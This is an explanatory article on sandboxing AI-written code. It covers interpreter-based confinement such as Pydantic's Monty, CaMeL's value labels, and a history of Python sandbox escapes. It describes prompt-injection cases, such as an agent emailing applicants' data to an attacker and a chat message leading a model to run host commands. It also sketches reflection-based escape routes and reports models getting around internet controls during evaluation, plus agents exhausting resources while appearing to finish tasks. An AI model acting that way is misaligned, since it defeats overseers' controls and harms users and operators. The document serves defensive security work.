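# Sandboxing untrusted code written by AI models: interpreters and compiled isolation

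## Why code written by a model is untrusted, and what a sandbox must hold

A sandbox is a confined setting for running a program that the computer's operator does not trust. Web browsers have run scripts from strangers' pages this way for decades. Language models are now another source of untrusted programs. A model writes a short script, and other software runs it moments later, usually before anyone has read it. The confined program is called the *guest code*. The *host* is the program that runs the guest code, together with the machine beneath it, and the sandbox is meant to protect both. A *sandbox escape* happens when guest code reads, writes or does something on the host without permission.

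### From tool calls to programs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. The model produces only text, so a developer supplies a list of functions, or tools, and the model requests one by writing a marked message, usually in the data format JSON, with the function's name and arguments. According to *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai for the internet company Cloudflare, the surrounding program then pauses the model, parses the message, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model continues writing. Every intermediate result goes through the model, even when the model only copies it into the next call.

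A script that calls the same functions can skip most of these rounds. Pydantic, a company that makes Python software, tested both approaches on an agent that had three weather tools and was asked to compare London with Paris. With separate tool calls, the agent needed four trips to the model, 12.2 seconds and 4,100 input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill text). With one script, it needed two trips, 9.1 seconds and 3,300 tokens. The cost fell only from $0.019 to $0.017, a saving that Pydantic calls modest for such a simple task. The gap widens with bulky data and long tool lists. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools. In an example from Anthropic's post *Code execution with MCP*, an agent that loads only the tool descriptions it needs uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000.

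*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically required several tools, and had them act through Python code, JSON or plain text. Code gave the best or tied for best success rate for 12 of the 17. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. Those models are now several generations old, but the approach has reached products, and Cloudflare names this work as the inspiration for its Codemode software. The gains depend on the task. In company tests reported in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, scripts cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a benchmark with 75 tools and left accuracy unchanged, but they cost about 8% more on airline, retail and telecom tasks with one or two calls per turn.

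A very small program is enough to show what a sandbox has to deal with. Suppose a user wants the temperature in London in Fahrenheit, and the host offers a tool, `get_temp`, that returns degrees Celsius. The model writes:

```python
celsius = get_temp(lat=51.5, lng=-0.1)
fahrenheit = celsius * 9 / 5 + 32
fahrenheit
```

The value of the last line goes back to the host. OpenAI's developer guide *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends an ordinary tool call for a single lookup, so a deployed script would be longer than this one. Like nearly every guest program, though, this script computes with its own data and makes an *external call*, a request that host-side code carries out. Here, the host contacts the weather service and returns a number to the guest code.

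Sending programs instead of messages creates the security problem. A host can check a JSON message against its list of functions and reject anything else before acting. A script can contain any instructions, so the three lines above could have included an endless loop or an attempt to open a password file. Anthropic acknowledges that code from an agent needs sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

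### Mistakes, planted instructions and overreach

Models make mistakes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues built a sandbox to test Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing programs, partly because generated programs are "often incorrect" (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with a single attempt at each. Current models do far better, but agents now work on real files and live systems, where an error can do more damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Harmful writes, such as replacing a source file with a stub, made up 44% of them, deletions 39%, and leaks of secrets such as access keys 17%. Where the outcome is known, owners permanently lost some or all of the data in 40% of cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers 547 confirmed failures from GitHub issue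 trackers, where users publicly report software faults. The most consequential failures arose during ordinary tasks, without any misuse. Both collections depend on what people notice and report, so they are better evidence of the kinds of damage than of how often it happens.

The text that a model reads can also carry instructions from someone else. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. A model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and no method yet reliably makes it follow the request while treating the email only as data. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026) gives the example of a wedding-planning agent that reads contracts and guests' replies and can email vendors. A hostile reply could lead it to look up the private budget and send a vendor changes that it falsely says the couple approved.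 If such an agent acts by writing scripts, the attacker can in effect control what the scripts do.

How often this happens outside the laboratory is less clear. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 agent incidents, including 89 demonstrated attacks, 76 of them prompt injections. Only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild are prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker, so the agents' own actions account for most of the known harm. But successful attackers have little reason to publish, so two is probably an undercount.

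A capable model may also pursue its task past the limits its operators set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Overreach makes different demands on a sandbox than honest error does. A mistaken script may well delete a file within its reach, but it will rarely hit the exact sequence of operations that triggers a flaw in the sandbox itself, whereas a model searching for a way around an obstacle might find that sequence.

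Nobody can tell from a script alone which of these causes produced it, so designers plan for the worst case. In the usual threat model, guest code may be any program, written by an author who has studied the sandbox's source code and can try again after each failure. Lovell argues that since prompt injection remains unsolved, designers should expect agent code to eventually attempt something forbidden, and should limit what it can do instead of trusting the agent to behave. The software that must work correctly for those limits to hold is called the *trusted computing base*. A smaller one has fewer places for a fatal bug, although size is a poor measure of how carefully it was written.

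### The four things a sandbox confines

*Memory* matters most when guest code and host share one process, which is a running program with its own memory. The host's part of that memory may hold access keys, other users' data and the records that determine what the host does next. The weather script needs room for only a few numbers, but a flaw that let it read outside that space could expose a key, and one that let it write there might let it take control of the host. It could then do anything the host can do, so a failure to confine memory can defeat the sandbox's other protections.

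*Effects on the outside world* are whatever guest code changes or sends beyond its own memory, such as files, network traffic or other programs. To produce them, a process has to make a *system call*, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel decides whether to allow the request mostly by which user started the process, so an ordinary Python program can open any file that its user can open, whether or not the task requires it. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, the power a program has merely by running in a certain process. A *capability*, by contrast, is a specific power that the host gives to guest code, and a guest confined to its capabilities can use nothing else. In the weather script, the only capability is `get_temp`.

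Varda and Pai compare two ways to give a script access to a private service. On most platforms, the script gets general network access and a secret key, and the operator then tries to filter the traffic. Cloudflare's sandbox blocks the network and gives the script an object that represents one service. The host keeps the key and adds it to each request, so the script has no key to leak. OpenAI's runtime for JavaScript written by a model follows the same pattern. It has no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs, and it reaches external systems only through tools the developer has enabled.

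*Resources* are processor time, memory, disk space and network capacity. An endless loop in the weather script could stop the host from doing other work, even though it would not read or change anything there. Resources can run out this way without an attacker. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep the boundaries of their tasks, agents needlessly exhausted the environment's resources in up to 35.17% of cases, and they often misbehaved while appearing to complete their work.

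*Information* covers what guest code can learn and what it can pass on. It overlaps with memory and effects, but a sandbox can leak information even if the guest code never escapes. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* describes a developer who gives a sandbox a private code repository and puts an access token in the download address. The download program saves that address in a file inside the sandbox, where any code that the project's tests load can read it. That code could then send the token to any network destination the host allows. Cloudflare also recommends that an application check the sandbox's results as it would check user input. For the same problem, Lovell cites Meta's rule that, until prompt injection is solved, an agent should have at most two of the following: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the power to change things or communicate externally.

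*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 tests for environments that run code written by models. Nineteen check whether code can gather information about the system, its directories and its files' metadata. Seventeen check whether it can read, change or take control of files, eight whether it can communicate with the outside, and seven whether it can perform dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. None checks whether code can read the host program's memory. The suite focuses on Linux containers, where the kernel already separates the memory of different processes. Code that runs in the same process as its host lacks this protection, so the sandbox must provide it.

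### Where the boundary can stand

Operating systems offer several ways to confine whole programs. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted set of files, other processes and network connections. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw there can expose the host. Chen and colleagues chose gVisor for Codex's programs because they worried that a malicious container could compromise the host. gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that stands between the container and the real kernel and emulates the host's resources. The team also added firewall rules that blocked every connection except those needed to control the experiment. A small virtual machine goes further by giving guest code its own complete kernel on simulated hardware, so the boundary is the software that simulates the hardware. All three can provide something close to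 a full computer, in which ordinary Python and its libraries work. However, they do not separate the programs inside. Cloudflare warns that processes in one container can read the same files, and advises a separate sandbox for each user or job.

Pydantic objects that this approach is backwards, because the operator starts with a machine that can do everything and must then find and remove each dangerous part. The alternative starts with no powers and adds capabilities one at a time, with no separate machine to start and pay for. Lovell draws the same contrast. Both have an interest in the alternative because they publish software that confines code inside the host's process, though Lovell's employer, LangChain, also offers remote containers. The alternative suits the weather script, which needs one function and some arithmetic, much better than a script that must install packages and build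 a software project.

There are two main ways to confine code inside a process, and they differ in what the processor runs. An *interpreter* is a program that reads another program and carries out its steps. Many interpreters first translate the text into *bytecode*, a compact list of instructions for an imaginary machine. The second line of the weather script becomes roughly these steps: fetch `celsius`, fetch 9, multiply, fetch 5, divide, fetch 32, add, store the result as `fahrenheit`. For each instruction the interpreter runs a piece of its own machine code, so the processor never runs an instruction that the guest supplied. A confining interpreter, such as Pydantic's Monty, carries out every memory access and external call on the guest's behalf and offers no operation that reaches anything else.

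A *compiler* instead translates the guest program into machine code that the processor runs directly, so the translation has to make the code safe. The compiler emits only instructions that keep each memory access within a region reserved for the guest, and the code can leave that region only through external calls that the host provides. WebAssembly, a portable bytecode that both browsers and servers run, is the best-known basis for this method.

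The two methods therefore have different trusted computing bases. An interpreter's isolation fails if its own code mishandles an operation that the guest program triggers. Compiled isolation can fail because of a single wrong instruction in the compiler's output, even when the original program was valid. Both methods also rely on host functions. If `get_temp` fetched any web address its caller chose, the weather script could use it to get out of either sandbox.

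## How an interpreter confines code

CPython, the standard Python interpreter, runs a program's bytecode in a loop written in C. Monty works the same way but its loop is written in Rust, according to Talk Python's *Monty* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Monty's creator, Samuel Colvin. What an interpreter can confine depends on what its loop does.

### One turn of the loop

Many interpreters keep their working values on a stack. Each operation takes its inputs from the top of the stack and leaves its result there. Suppose `get_temp` has returned 20.0 degrees. The second line of the weather script, `fahrenheit = celsius * 9 / 5 + 32`, then runs like this:

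| Operation | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| fetch `celsius` | 20.0 |
| fetch 9 | 20.0, 9 |
| multiply | 180.0 |
| fetch 5 | 180.0, 5 |
| divide | 36.0 |
| fetch 32 | 36.0, 32 |
| add | 68.0 |
| store as `fahrenheit` | empty |

Each row is one turn of the loop. The interpreter fetches the next operation, which is only a small number, and uses it to pick a *handler*, the piece of the interpreter's own machine code for that operation. The handlers are usually kept in a table, and the operation's number is the position to look up. *a stack based bytecode vm for lattice*, a developer's post about an interpreter he wrote, describes a table of 100 handlers.

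The multiply handler then checks the types of its operands. It can do this because every value is an object, a record in the interpreter's own memory that holds a type and some contents. If the operands are a number and a dictionary, the handler raises a `TypeError` inside the guest program. If both are numbers, it multiplies them, creates a new object for 180.0 and puts it on the stack, and the loop continues with the next operation.

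Reading from memory follows the same pattern. If the script had a list called `temps` and evaluated `temps[i]`, the handler would do roughly this:

```
index  = take the top value from the stack
target = take the next value from the stack
if target is not a list:       raise TypeError in the guest
if index is not an integer:    raise TypeError in the guest
if index is outside the list:  raise IndexError in the guest
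put target's item number index on the stack
```

The guest program names a list and a position in it, but it has no operation that takes a memory address. In machine code, by contrast, a load instruction treats a number as an address and reads whatever is there, as long as the operating system lets the process read that part of its memory. One of the host's access keys might lie a few thousand bytes away from `temps`, but the guest's language has no way to refer to it. This protection depends on the handler's checks. Without the last check, the guest could use a list of two temperatures to reach whatever came after it in memory.

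Guest code can perform only the operations that the interpreter implements. The guest supplies source text, which the interpreter's own compiler turns into bytecode, so the guest can run only the instructions that this compiler produces. The interpreter's developers wrote a handler for each instruction. A script can contain a valid Python request for a network connection, but if no handler can make one, the request ends in an error. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, Monty's bytecode machine has no access to files or sockets, rather than having access that is blocked. Monty supports `eval` and `exec`, the Python functions that run code a program has assembled as text. That code goes through the same compiler and runs under the same limits, so a script gains no extra abilities by using them.

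### The weather script in Monty

A host program needs only a few lines to run the weather script:

```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

def get_temp(lat, lng):
    return 20.0   # a real tool would ask a weather service

code = """
celsius = get_temp(lat=51.5, lng=-0.1)
fahrenheit = celsius * 9 / 5 + 32
fahrenheit
"""

tools = {'get_temp': get_temp}
with Monty() as workers, workers.checkout() as session:
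    answer = session.feed_run(code, external_lookup=tools)
print(answer)
```

`Monty()` sets up a pool of worker processes, and `checkout` reserves one for this session. The worker parses the script, compiles it to bytecode and starts the loop.

The first line calls `get_temp`, which the script never defined. Ordinary Python would stop with a `NameError`. Monty evaluates the arguments, 51.5 and -0.1, and then suspends. The loop stops, the worker keeps the program's state, and the host receives a record with the function's name and arguments. Pydantic's *Host Functions* states, "The interpreter never calls out". The host looks up `get_temp` in the `external_lookup` table that its developer supplied, runs the real function in its own process with the host's full authority, and resumes the worker with the result. Monty converts the result to one of its own number objects and stores it as `celsius`.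 The interpreter then runs the remaining lines and returns 68.0 to the host.

If a script reads an undefined name without calling it, the program also suspends and waits for a value. Pydantic specifies a `NameError` if the host has nothing under that name. The host therefore holds the complete list of what the script can use, and it can add a tool without changing the interpreter.

Other interpreters usually run a host function as a callback, so the interpreter is still in the middle of an operation while the host code runs. A suspended Monty program is data that the host can save, so the host can shut the worker down and continue days later. Pydantic puts the size of such a snapshot at a few kilobytes. The host can also handle each suspension itself instead of having Monty's library answer it automatically, so it can log a call, limit how often the script makes it, or wait for a person to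 approve it.

Monty also limits what passes between the script and the host. It converts each result into one of its own types and rejects any it cannot represent. If the script passes Python's `open` function as an argument, the host receives a stand-in with that name, never its own `open`. When a host function fails, the script can see the error's type and message but not the host's traceback, which lists the code locations that led to the error.

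Guest code in Monty can reach the outside in three ways, all closed until the host opens them. It can call host functions such as `get_temp`, which the host can also group into modules for the script to import. It can use a host object through a wrapper that exposes only what the developer lists, and the list starts empty. In Pydantic's example, a bank account, the script can see the owner and the balance and can call `withdraw`, but it cannot call `close` because the developer did not list it. Every permitted method runs on the host with the host's full authority. The script can also use a host directory, which appears to it under a made-up path.

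By default, every session can read the system clock and use Python's `random` module without permission. The module starts from the worker machine's entropy, a supply of unpredictable numbers that the operating system collects. The host can freeze the clock or choose a fixed starting point for `random`. Random numbers give a script little power, but Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because a script can use it to measure how long things take.

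### The argument in four premises

The case for confinement by an interpreter comes down to four premises:

1. Guest code acts only through the interpreter's operations.
2. None of those operations reaches the host, except the listed external calls.
3. The interpreter carries out its operations as specified.
4. The listed calls grant no more than the host's developer intended.

If all four are true, guest code can do nothing on the host that the developer did not intend. Everything the code does is an operation, only the listed calls touch the host, those calls do only what the developer intended, and the machine works as described.

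A reader can check premises 1 and 2 without running anything, because they are properties of the design. An interpreter violates premise 1 if it lets guest code call compiled libraries, whose machine code is not subject to the loop, or if it contains a just-in-time compiler, because the processor then runs instructions made from the guest program. docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21*, the published description of Monty's core, lists no CPython, no C dependencies and no foreign function interface, which is the usual way for a program in one language to call compiled code in another. For premise 2, a reviewer looks for any code in the interpreter that talks to the operating system. This is easier with Monty because the code that performs file operations is in a separate package from the interpreter. A reviewer would still list access to the clock and entropy as exceptions.

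These properties come from Monty's interpreter, so using Monty's client library doesn't guarantee them. The library can also connect to a remote worker, and Pydantic warns that the worker may be ordinary CPython with full access to its machine. In that case, only the container or virtual machine around the worker confines the code.

Premise 3 is the hardest of the four to establish because it covers every handler and built-in function, including sorting, text formatting and the parser. The premises that the design was supposed to settle also depend on it. If one handler writes past the end of a list, guest code may be able to change the records that determine what the loop does next, and the processor may then do things that correspond to no operation. Rust helps because its compiler rejects most code that could reach outside an object or use it after its memory has been released. But it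 permits such code in sections marked `unsafe`, and it does not catch a handler that is memory-safe but wrong.

Monty's developers have gathered evidence for premise 3. They run the same generated programs in Monty and CPython and compare the output byte for byte. They also feed Monty random input, and Talk Python reports that this has uncovered crashes, stack overflows and unexpected memory use. Pydantic pays a bounty for working attacks. These methods only find faults on inputs that somebody has tried, and an attacker will look for faults on other inputs.

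Pydantic plans for the possibility that its interpreter, Monty, will fail. Its launch post in early 2026 presented running Monty inside the host's process as an advantage. The current Python and JavaScript packages do not offer this mode because, according to Pydantic, a Monty process can never be fully safe from crashes that adversarial code causes through memory errors. The local packages run Monty in a separate worker process that starts with an empty environment, and so without the host's secrets. The host treats every message from the worker as untrusted. The core package for Rust programs still runs in the calling process, and its description calls it experimental.

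The specification also has gaps, and premise 3 gives no protection where they occur. After a memory or time limit stops a script, Pydantic guarantees nothing about the state of the interpreter's objects, and the host should discard the session. Another gap involves saved snapshots, which hold the interpreter's internal state. The handlers treat this state as well formed because Monty's own code produced it, but anyone who can edit the saved bytes can skip the parser and the compiler. Pydantic therefore tells hosts to restore only unmodified snapshots whose origin they can establish.

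Premise 3 also has to be established again as the interpreter gains features. Willison (2026) tried Monty in the week of its release, when it could not define classes (*Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*). He did not think that mattered much, because a model that gets an error message can rewrite its script. Monty has since added classes, and Colvin's stated principle is to give models the Python they try to write. Each feature makes scripts more likely to work, but it also adds handlers that have to be correct.

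The interpreter cannot guarantee premise 4. Developers have to make sure it holds for each host function they write. Pydantic contrasts `read_customer(id)`, which is a tool, with `read_file(path)`, which in effect gives the code a filesystem.

### Interpreters not built for confinement, and emulators

Pydantic says Monty is neither CPython with restrictions nor Python compiled to WebAssembly.

An interpreter built for confinement, such as Monty, satisfies premises 1 and 2 by design. Colvin decided against Starlark, an older, deliberately small Python-like configuration language from Google, because he wanted the interpreter to support the code that models write. Monty will probably never run third-party Python packages, since many of them contain compiled code that depends on CPython's internal interface, and running that code would violate premise 1.

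A general interpreter with parts blocked starts with too much power, the same drawback that Pydantic sees in containers. CPython can open files, start programs and load compiled libraries, so premises 1 and 2 are both false until the developer has blocked every way to do these things. The advantage is that guest code can use the Python that models learned from and much of its library.

An emulator interprets the instructions of a real or imaginary machine instead of a language like Python. Each instruction does something simple, such as adding two numbers, jumping to another instruction or loading a number from an address. The guest can compute any address, but the address is only a position in an array that represents the guest machine's memory, and the load handler checks it against the array's length. Such an address is called an *emulated pointer*. A WebAssembly interpreter works this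 way, though WebAssembly can also be compiled to machine code.

An emulator can run a whole existing program, such as CPython, as the guest. A bug in CPython can then damage only the array, because CPython is no longer part of the trusted computing base. The emulator is trusted instead, and its handlers are much simpler than Python's. This makes premise 3 easier to establish, but programs run slowly because every Python operation takes many emulated instructions.

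Developers can also run one kind of interpreter inside another. Willison compiled Monty to WebAssembly and ran it in a browser. He also made a version that runs inside Pyodide, which is CPython compiled to WebAssembly. An attacker would have to defeat Monty and then the WebAssembly sandbox around it.

### Tracking where values come from

An agent can do harm even when all four premises hold. Suppose the host offers one function that reads a user's messages and another that sends money, and a hostile message contains a false account number. A script copies the number from the first function's result into the second's arguments. Every operation works as specified, and the host deliberately gave the script both functions. The host receives the number with the call, but it cannot tell whether the number came from the user or a stranger.

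An interpreter carries out every step of a program, so it can also record where each value came from. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses its interpreter this way. Its "capabilities" are notes attached to values, unlike the powers that a host gives to guest code, so *labels* is a clearer word for them.

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models, following a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and returns information that the interpreter stores in variables. Each value has a label listing its sources and who may read it. Whenever the plan calls a tool, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their labels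 to a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in the posts, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never sees the channel. The attacker can still post a false address, but its label shows that it came from the channel, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients denies the call. The same policy also denies the call when the address is genuine.

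CaMeL looks very strong on security and weak on usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, banking and travel tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put its completion rate at 67% and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two injections got through in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document demanded, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted that as a successful attack.

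Later reruns found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that also failed the user's task, often because the plan fetched the right documents and then ended without an answer. An agent that does nothing resists every attack, so the attack success rate means little without the task completion rate. Researchers with competing systems ran both tests, and they had to adapt CaMeL's code to other models and interfaces, which may account for some of the loss.

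Using AgentDojo's banking tasks and two models, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on and off, which separates the effect of the labels from the effect of splitting the model. Turning the policies on reduced completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with one model and from 34 to 18 with the other. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 finished runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. About two thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan in advance was enough to defeat them. The labels would matter more than they did on this benchmark if attackers knew the likely plan and targeted its data.

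One attack that succeeded without policies shows how the split can fail. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a plan that looped over those instructions, with a branch for every available tool. The plan was in effect a small interpreter for the attacker's text, so that text could again determine what the agent did.

The labels also have flaws. CaMeL raises a variable's label when an assignment under a secret condition runs. If the assignment does not run, the variable keeps its public label, although its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. Garby and colleagues trace this weakness to work by Fenton in 1974. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text made the value trusted. This is premise 3 applied to the record-keeping instead of memory.

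Secrets can also leak through the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, which asks for a new plan and starts again when a plan fails. This loop keeps no labels, and whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can leak the secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers acknowledge the problem and censor error messages to reduce it, without a formal guarantee. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a loop runs, the presence of an error and a program's running time can each reveal a secret in the same indirect way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL also assumes a trustworthy request and correct policies, and that several permitted data flows may be harmful in combination.

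To try to close these gaps, Garby and colleagues later built an interpreter in which every step propagates labels. They proved with a proof checker that untrusted or secret inputs cannot influence protected results, except through whether the program finishes. With enforcement on, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, while CaMeL completed 18 with the same model. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. The agent can complete as many tasks as it does partly because a command lets the plan mark an untrusted value as trustworthy, and both successful attacks used that command. Removing it stopped those attacks but also made some legitimate tasks fail.

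Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before it runs. They translate it into a finite set of states and use a standard verification program to test rules about the order of events, for example that an approval must come before an agent disconnects a machine from the network. A plan that breaks a rule goes back to the model with an example of how it fails. The translation allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the check can reject a safe plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also checks code before it runs, using the compiler of the language Scala, which tracks the powers that each piece of code can use and forbids the language features that would hide them.

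These protections fail if a value loses its label when it passes to another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, with policies off, and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database passed through two agents as data and did no harm. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker's address. In their larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with a version that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

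## Blocking parts of a general-purpose interpreter

A developer can take CPython and block whatever looks dangerous instead of building an interpreter for confinement. Programmers have tried blocking parts of CPython for more than twenty years, mostly without success.

### Absent and blocked capabilities

A capability is *absent* if guest code has no way to reach it, and *blocked* if a way exists but a check prevents its use. Network access, for example, is absent from Monty. In CPython, a developer can hide the name of the built-in file-opening function, `open`, from guest code, but the function stays in the process and other routes to it remain.

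Python has many other routes because it is a *reflective* language, which means that a running program can examine its own parts. In the weather script, `celsius` is only a number, yet a route leads from it to most of the running system:

```
the number in celsius
  -> its class
  -> the class that all other classes build on
  -> the other classes now loaded in the process
  -> a class that can open files or start programs
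```

The script never uses the name `open`, and every step relies on a normal Python feature of the kind that debuggers and testing tools need. Another route starts from an error object, which keeps a record of the function calls in progress. Each record gives access to that function's variables, so if host code called the script in the same interpreter, the script can reach the host's variables too.

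The objects in a Python process therefore form a network, and blocking confines a determined attacker only if it cuts every path from the objects the guest holds to the ones that can harm the host. The list of forbidden names has to cover paths that nobody has thought of yet, including any that later versions of Python add. If an interpreter is instead built without a dangerous capability, the developer needs to know only what the interpreter contains.

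### From rexec to pysandbox

Python's standard library once had two modules for restricting untrusted code. `rexec` ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions and modules, and `Bastion` controlled which attributes of an object the code could use. Python 2.2 redesigned the language's classes in 2001, and the new design made it possible to bypass both modules. The developers disabled them in version 2.3 and left them out of Python 3.

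In pysandbox, the CPython developer Victor Stinner built on an earlier attempt by a developer called Tav, who had challenged CPython's developers to break his sandbox and quickly saw them do it. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes two policies, a list of allowed built-in functions and a list of forbidden object attributes, the second of which had to anticipate every escape route.

In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) reports that three months after the first release, someone found a way for guest code to alter the dictionary in which Python keeps its built-in functions. Guest code could then tamper with the functions that enforced the sandbox. Stinner wanted to replace the dictionary with a protected type, but CPython's main loop accepted only a real dictionary. He instead blocked the common ways of removing dictionary entries, but someone then found another method that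 changed the dictionary.

In 2013, a security challenge produced two more escapes in less than a day. One used Python's syntax error message, which quotes the faulty line. Guest code could make Python quote a line from any file on the disk. The other used the route from an error object to the host's variables. Stinner fixed both, but he took the first as proof that the design was wrong, because an unrelated function could read files even though he had blocked the functions that open them.

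Stinner gave two further reasons. First, the trusted computing base was all of CPython, and two of its source directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. Second, the protections had made the sandbox nearly useless. Guest code could not delete a dictionary entry, the host could not pass it arbitrary objects, and he thought pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. He had originally hoped to add pysandbox to CPython. The project's README now advises users to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

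In 2016, Jon Ribbens challenged the same mailing list to break a different filter, which analysed a script's syntax before running it and replaced the function that reads attributes. Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, reported many problems, including another way to read attributes that bypassed both measures. Stinner also pointed out, in a message that D'Aprano (2016) quotes in *Challenge*, that although the filter seemed to allow few names, Python's string type alone is about 20,000 lines of C. Ribbens accepted that his approach depended on CPython having no code-execution bugs.

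### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython accepts a subset of Python and rewrites the sensitive operations in it. When a script reads an object's attribute, the rewritten code calls a *guard*, a function supplied by the host that decides whether to allow the access. This resembles mediation, in which a trusted component checks every access, but CPython still runs the rewritten code, so any access that the rewriting misses goes unchecked.

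OSV's *GHSA-wqc8-x2pr-7jqh* (2023), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the first such route. RestrictedPython did not check access to the records Python keeps of running functions, so guest code could reach them through generators, which are functions that pause and resume. An attacker could then run any code on the host. Versions 5.3 and 6.1 closed the route. Only sites that let untrusted users write Python were at risk, and GitLab describes this setup as likely to be extremely rare among users of the web systems Zope and Plone.

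A flaw in text formatting came to light a month later. Python's format strings can look up an object's attributes, then the attributes of those attributes, without calling the guard. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023), anyone who controlled the format string could read every object reachable this way. (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed flaws.) The problem affected all known versions until 5.4 and 6.2 fixed it. A later entry in Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for RestrictedPython in pypi* describes a leak through an attribute that Python 3.10 added to error objects.

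The next flaw was in CPython itself. When a script used `try/except*`, a form of error handling added in Python 3.11, the interpreter could treat an object of one type as another. Tenable's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) lists RestrictedPython versions from 6.0 up to 8.0 as open to bypass through this bug. RestrictedPython's maintainers removed support for the feature because filtering names could not fix the interpreter.

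In August 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) reported that the check on the names of function arguments had missed one kind of argument, which Python 3.8 had introduced almost seven years earlier. Guest code could use it to replace the guard with its own function. Version 8.3.0 fixed this. The bypass leads to code execution on the host only in applications that also handle the guest's objects unsafely. GitLab classifies the flaw as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". Three of these five flaws involved features that Python added between 2019 and 2022, so the maintainers have to re-examine the filter whenever Python adds features.

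### The local executor in smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for agents that act by writing Python. Its local executor resembles Monty in that it does not pass the script to CPython. It parses the script into a syntax tree, in which `celsius * 9 / 5 + 32` is an addition with a division beneath it and a multiplication beneath that, and carries out the operations one by one. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the script can import only listed modules, the executor caps the number of operations, and any operation that the executor does not define causes an error.

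The executor is a Python program, though, and the guest's values are ordinary CPython objects. When a script calls a function in a permitted module, CPython runs that function directly, outside the executor's step-by-step control. This violates premise 1 of the case for interpreters, that guest code acts only through the interpreter's operations. The executor therefore has to recognise every dangerous object that an ordinary operation might return.

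In *Smoltalk*, a study from IBM's X-Force Red security team, Merrill described a way around the import restrictions in smolagents, which he found soon after the library's release. The default list of permitted imports held eleven harmless-looking modules, but at least three, including `random`, import the module that runs operating-system commands. The executor refused a direct import of that module, but guest code could reach it through a permitted one. Merrill also wrote a chat message that led the library's default model to produce such code, which ran a command on the host. He expected the message to work less well on other models, but he argued that an application should not depend on its model to refuse. The smolagents team quickly fixed the flaw, and Hugging Face has described a check on every value that an operation returns.

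More escapes followed:

| Disclosed | Class of flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | approved modules and functions allowed arbitrary code on the host | version 1.17.0 |
| September 2025 | incomplete checks on the special attributes that expose Python's internals | version 1.21.0 |
| March 2026 | the September fix was incomplete | none listed in late May 2026 |

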